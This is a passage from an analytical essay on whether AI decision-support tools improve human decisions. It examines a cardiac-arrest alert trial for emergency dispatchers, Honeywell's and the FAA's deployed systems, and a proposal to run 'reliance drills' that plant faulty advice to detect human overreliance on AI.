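When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomly decided whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They took 1.72 minutes from the start of the call to recognise an arrest with the alert and 1.70 minutes without it. The software detected arrests about 20 seconds earlier than the dispatchers recognised them. If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised all the arrests in the trial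 and done so sooner.

This software made no measurable difference to how quickly dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise it as faster than dispatchers and better at finding cardiac arrests. The same caution applies to the figures for kick detectors.

The trial could hardly have shown a large benefit, though. It covered only calls in which the software suspected a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of those without help. The largest possible gain was 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a gain of 10. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the trial's counts, runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so a worthwhile improvement remains possible.

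Dispatchers had good reason to hesitate, because 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts assigned to be shown were false. That is nearly five false alerts for each real one, close to the rate assumed earlier for kicks. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or 28 for each extra arrest. The tool also showed no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers could not see which of the caller's words had triggered an alert.

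The trial can't show how false alerts affected dispatchers, because the researchers excluded those calls from the main analysis. They also randomised calls rather than dispatchers, so the same people handled calls with and without visible alerts. If dispatchers had learned to ignore the display after months of false alerts, the trial would have measured the benefit to sceptical users rather than new ones. If they had come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, they may have done worse on the calls without a visible alert, which would make the alerts look more effective.

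In live use, the software was also unavailable for about a quarter of the 226,130 calls that arrived during the trial. Laboratory experiments seldom include such gaps, but people who depend on a tool have to cope with them.

### What current deployments measure

Companies and agencies now report results from much larger systems, but most of these results are not about decisions. Honeywell released an assistant for plant control rooms in April 2026, after pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies. In the pilots, it made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents would normally have occurred, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026).

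That is far more notice than the 28 seconds in the Early Warning experiment, and it could give an operator time to check the cause. But it measures the time available before an alarm, not how soon operators decided. The article doesn't report how many warnings were false or missed, or how often operators took the right action. An average lead time can be long because the software predicts only the slow, easy incidents. It is also hard to tell whether a warning was correct once operators have acted on it, as with the kick predictions described earlier.

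The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published figures for SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). The system combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather, traffic and staffing, to predict congestion and suggest changes to routes and schedules. FAA specialists pass recommendations to a national command centre, which sends them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them.

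The FAA said on 10 November 2026 that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since 21 September, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight (AVweb, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). The agency's chief technology officer later told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the number was more than 200 (*Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). At 10 minutes each, 200 flights would have saved about 33 hours of flying time in total.

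The hours saved are flight time and don't measure how quickly managers make decisions. A manager could spend longer than before on a recommendation that shortens a flight by ten minutes. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) notes that the FAA also did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with. Dispatchers and controllers reroute flights around storms without SMART too, and some of these aircraft might have taken the shorter route anyway, so the obvious comparison, with the airline's planned route, could overstate the savings. A shortcut for one flight can also delay another that needs the same airspace.

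Delta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 of 58 reroute recommendations, or 86%. That rate doesn't show how many of the decisions were correct. The managers may have been right to accept all 50 and reject the other eight, or they may have accepted some bad routes because checking them took too long. To find out, the FAA would need a standard for a good reroute, such as no added delay to other traffic, and would have to apply it to both accepted and rejected recommendations.

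A bad recommendation from SMART would probably have mild consequences, because controllers still keep aircraft apart. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* says the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. SMART is therefore a poor guide to how a driller would respond to "mud transfer", even if its savings are real.

The FAA has so far published little about testing SMART. On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards the system had to meet before going nationwide. SMART was extended to all 22 of the country's en-route control centres in November, 50 days after launch, but the statement announcing this did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The controllers' union says it had no part in designing or testing the system.

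### Planting wrong advice on purpose

A company can test whether its staff notice errors in decision support it has already installed. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose deliberately making a system's advice worse and watching what users do. Users who follow the bad advice instead of rejecting it may be relying on the system too much. Companies already run similar tests by sending their employees fake scam emails.

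The organisers first choose an error that is serious enough to matter but not too obvious. When speed matters, Hunter and colleagues suggest making the advice bad enough that its harm outweighs the time it saves, since a quick answer with a trivial flaw may still be better than a slow one. The organisers then assess the risk, run the drill, and check afterwards that nobody came to harm. People who fail get a warning the first time and training if they fail again. If many people fail, the company may need to add safeguards or remove the system.

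An unannounced drill during normal work is the most realistic but also the most dangerous. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where time is short, decisions are irreversible or there are few safeguards, and say that some settings, such as nuclear command, should never have live drills. Displaying "mud transfer" during a real kick would be unacceptable. A rig supervisor could instead stage a harmless pit gain while the software displays a false explanation, and see whether the driller calls the pits or does a flow check. A real kick could still begin during the exercise, so a second person would have to watch the true readings and be ready to stop the exercise.

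A failed drill doesn't by itself prove overreliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. Some drillers would misread the staged gain even without software. The company could estimate how many by staging the same gain for other drillers with no diagnosis on the screen.

Measuring overreliance this way would also take many drills. If 10 of 50 drillers fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. That is enough to show a problem across a fleet, but a single failure is weak evidence about an individual driller. Repeating the drills each year with different drillers could reveal growing overreliance, provided they hadn't heard about earlier drills and become more alert.

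A drill may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In the life-support experiment, seeing an early failure made people more careful. More checking isn't always better. On the invented figures used earlier, a driller whose software is wrong once in 1,000 messages would lose time overall by doing a flow check after every message, unless missed kicks did much more harm than assumed.

Hunter and colleagues warn that users may overcorrect and start rejecting good advice, so a company should track that too. Staff may also become anxious about being tricked, or turn to unmonitored AI tools. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining each drill to the people involved afterwards. They propose the drills but leave it to future experiments to test whether drills reduce overreliance enough to justify the trouble.
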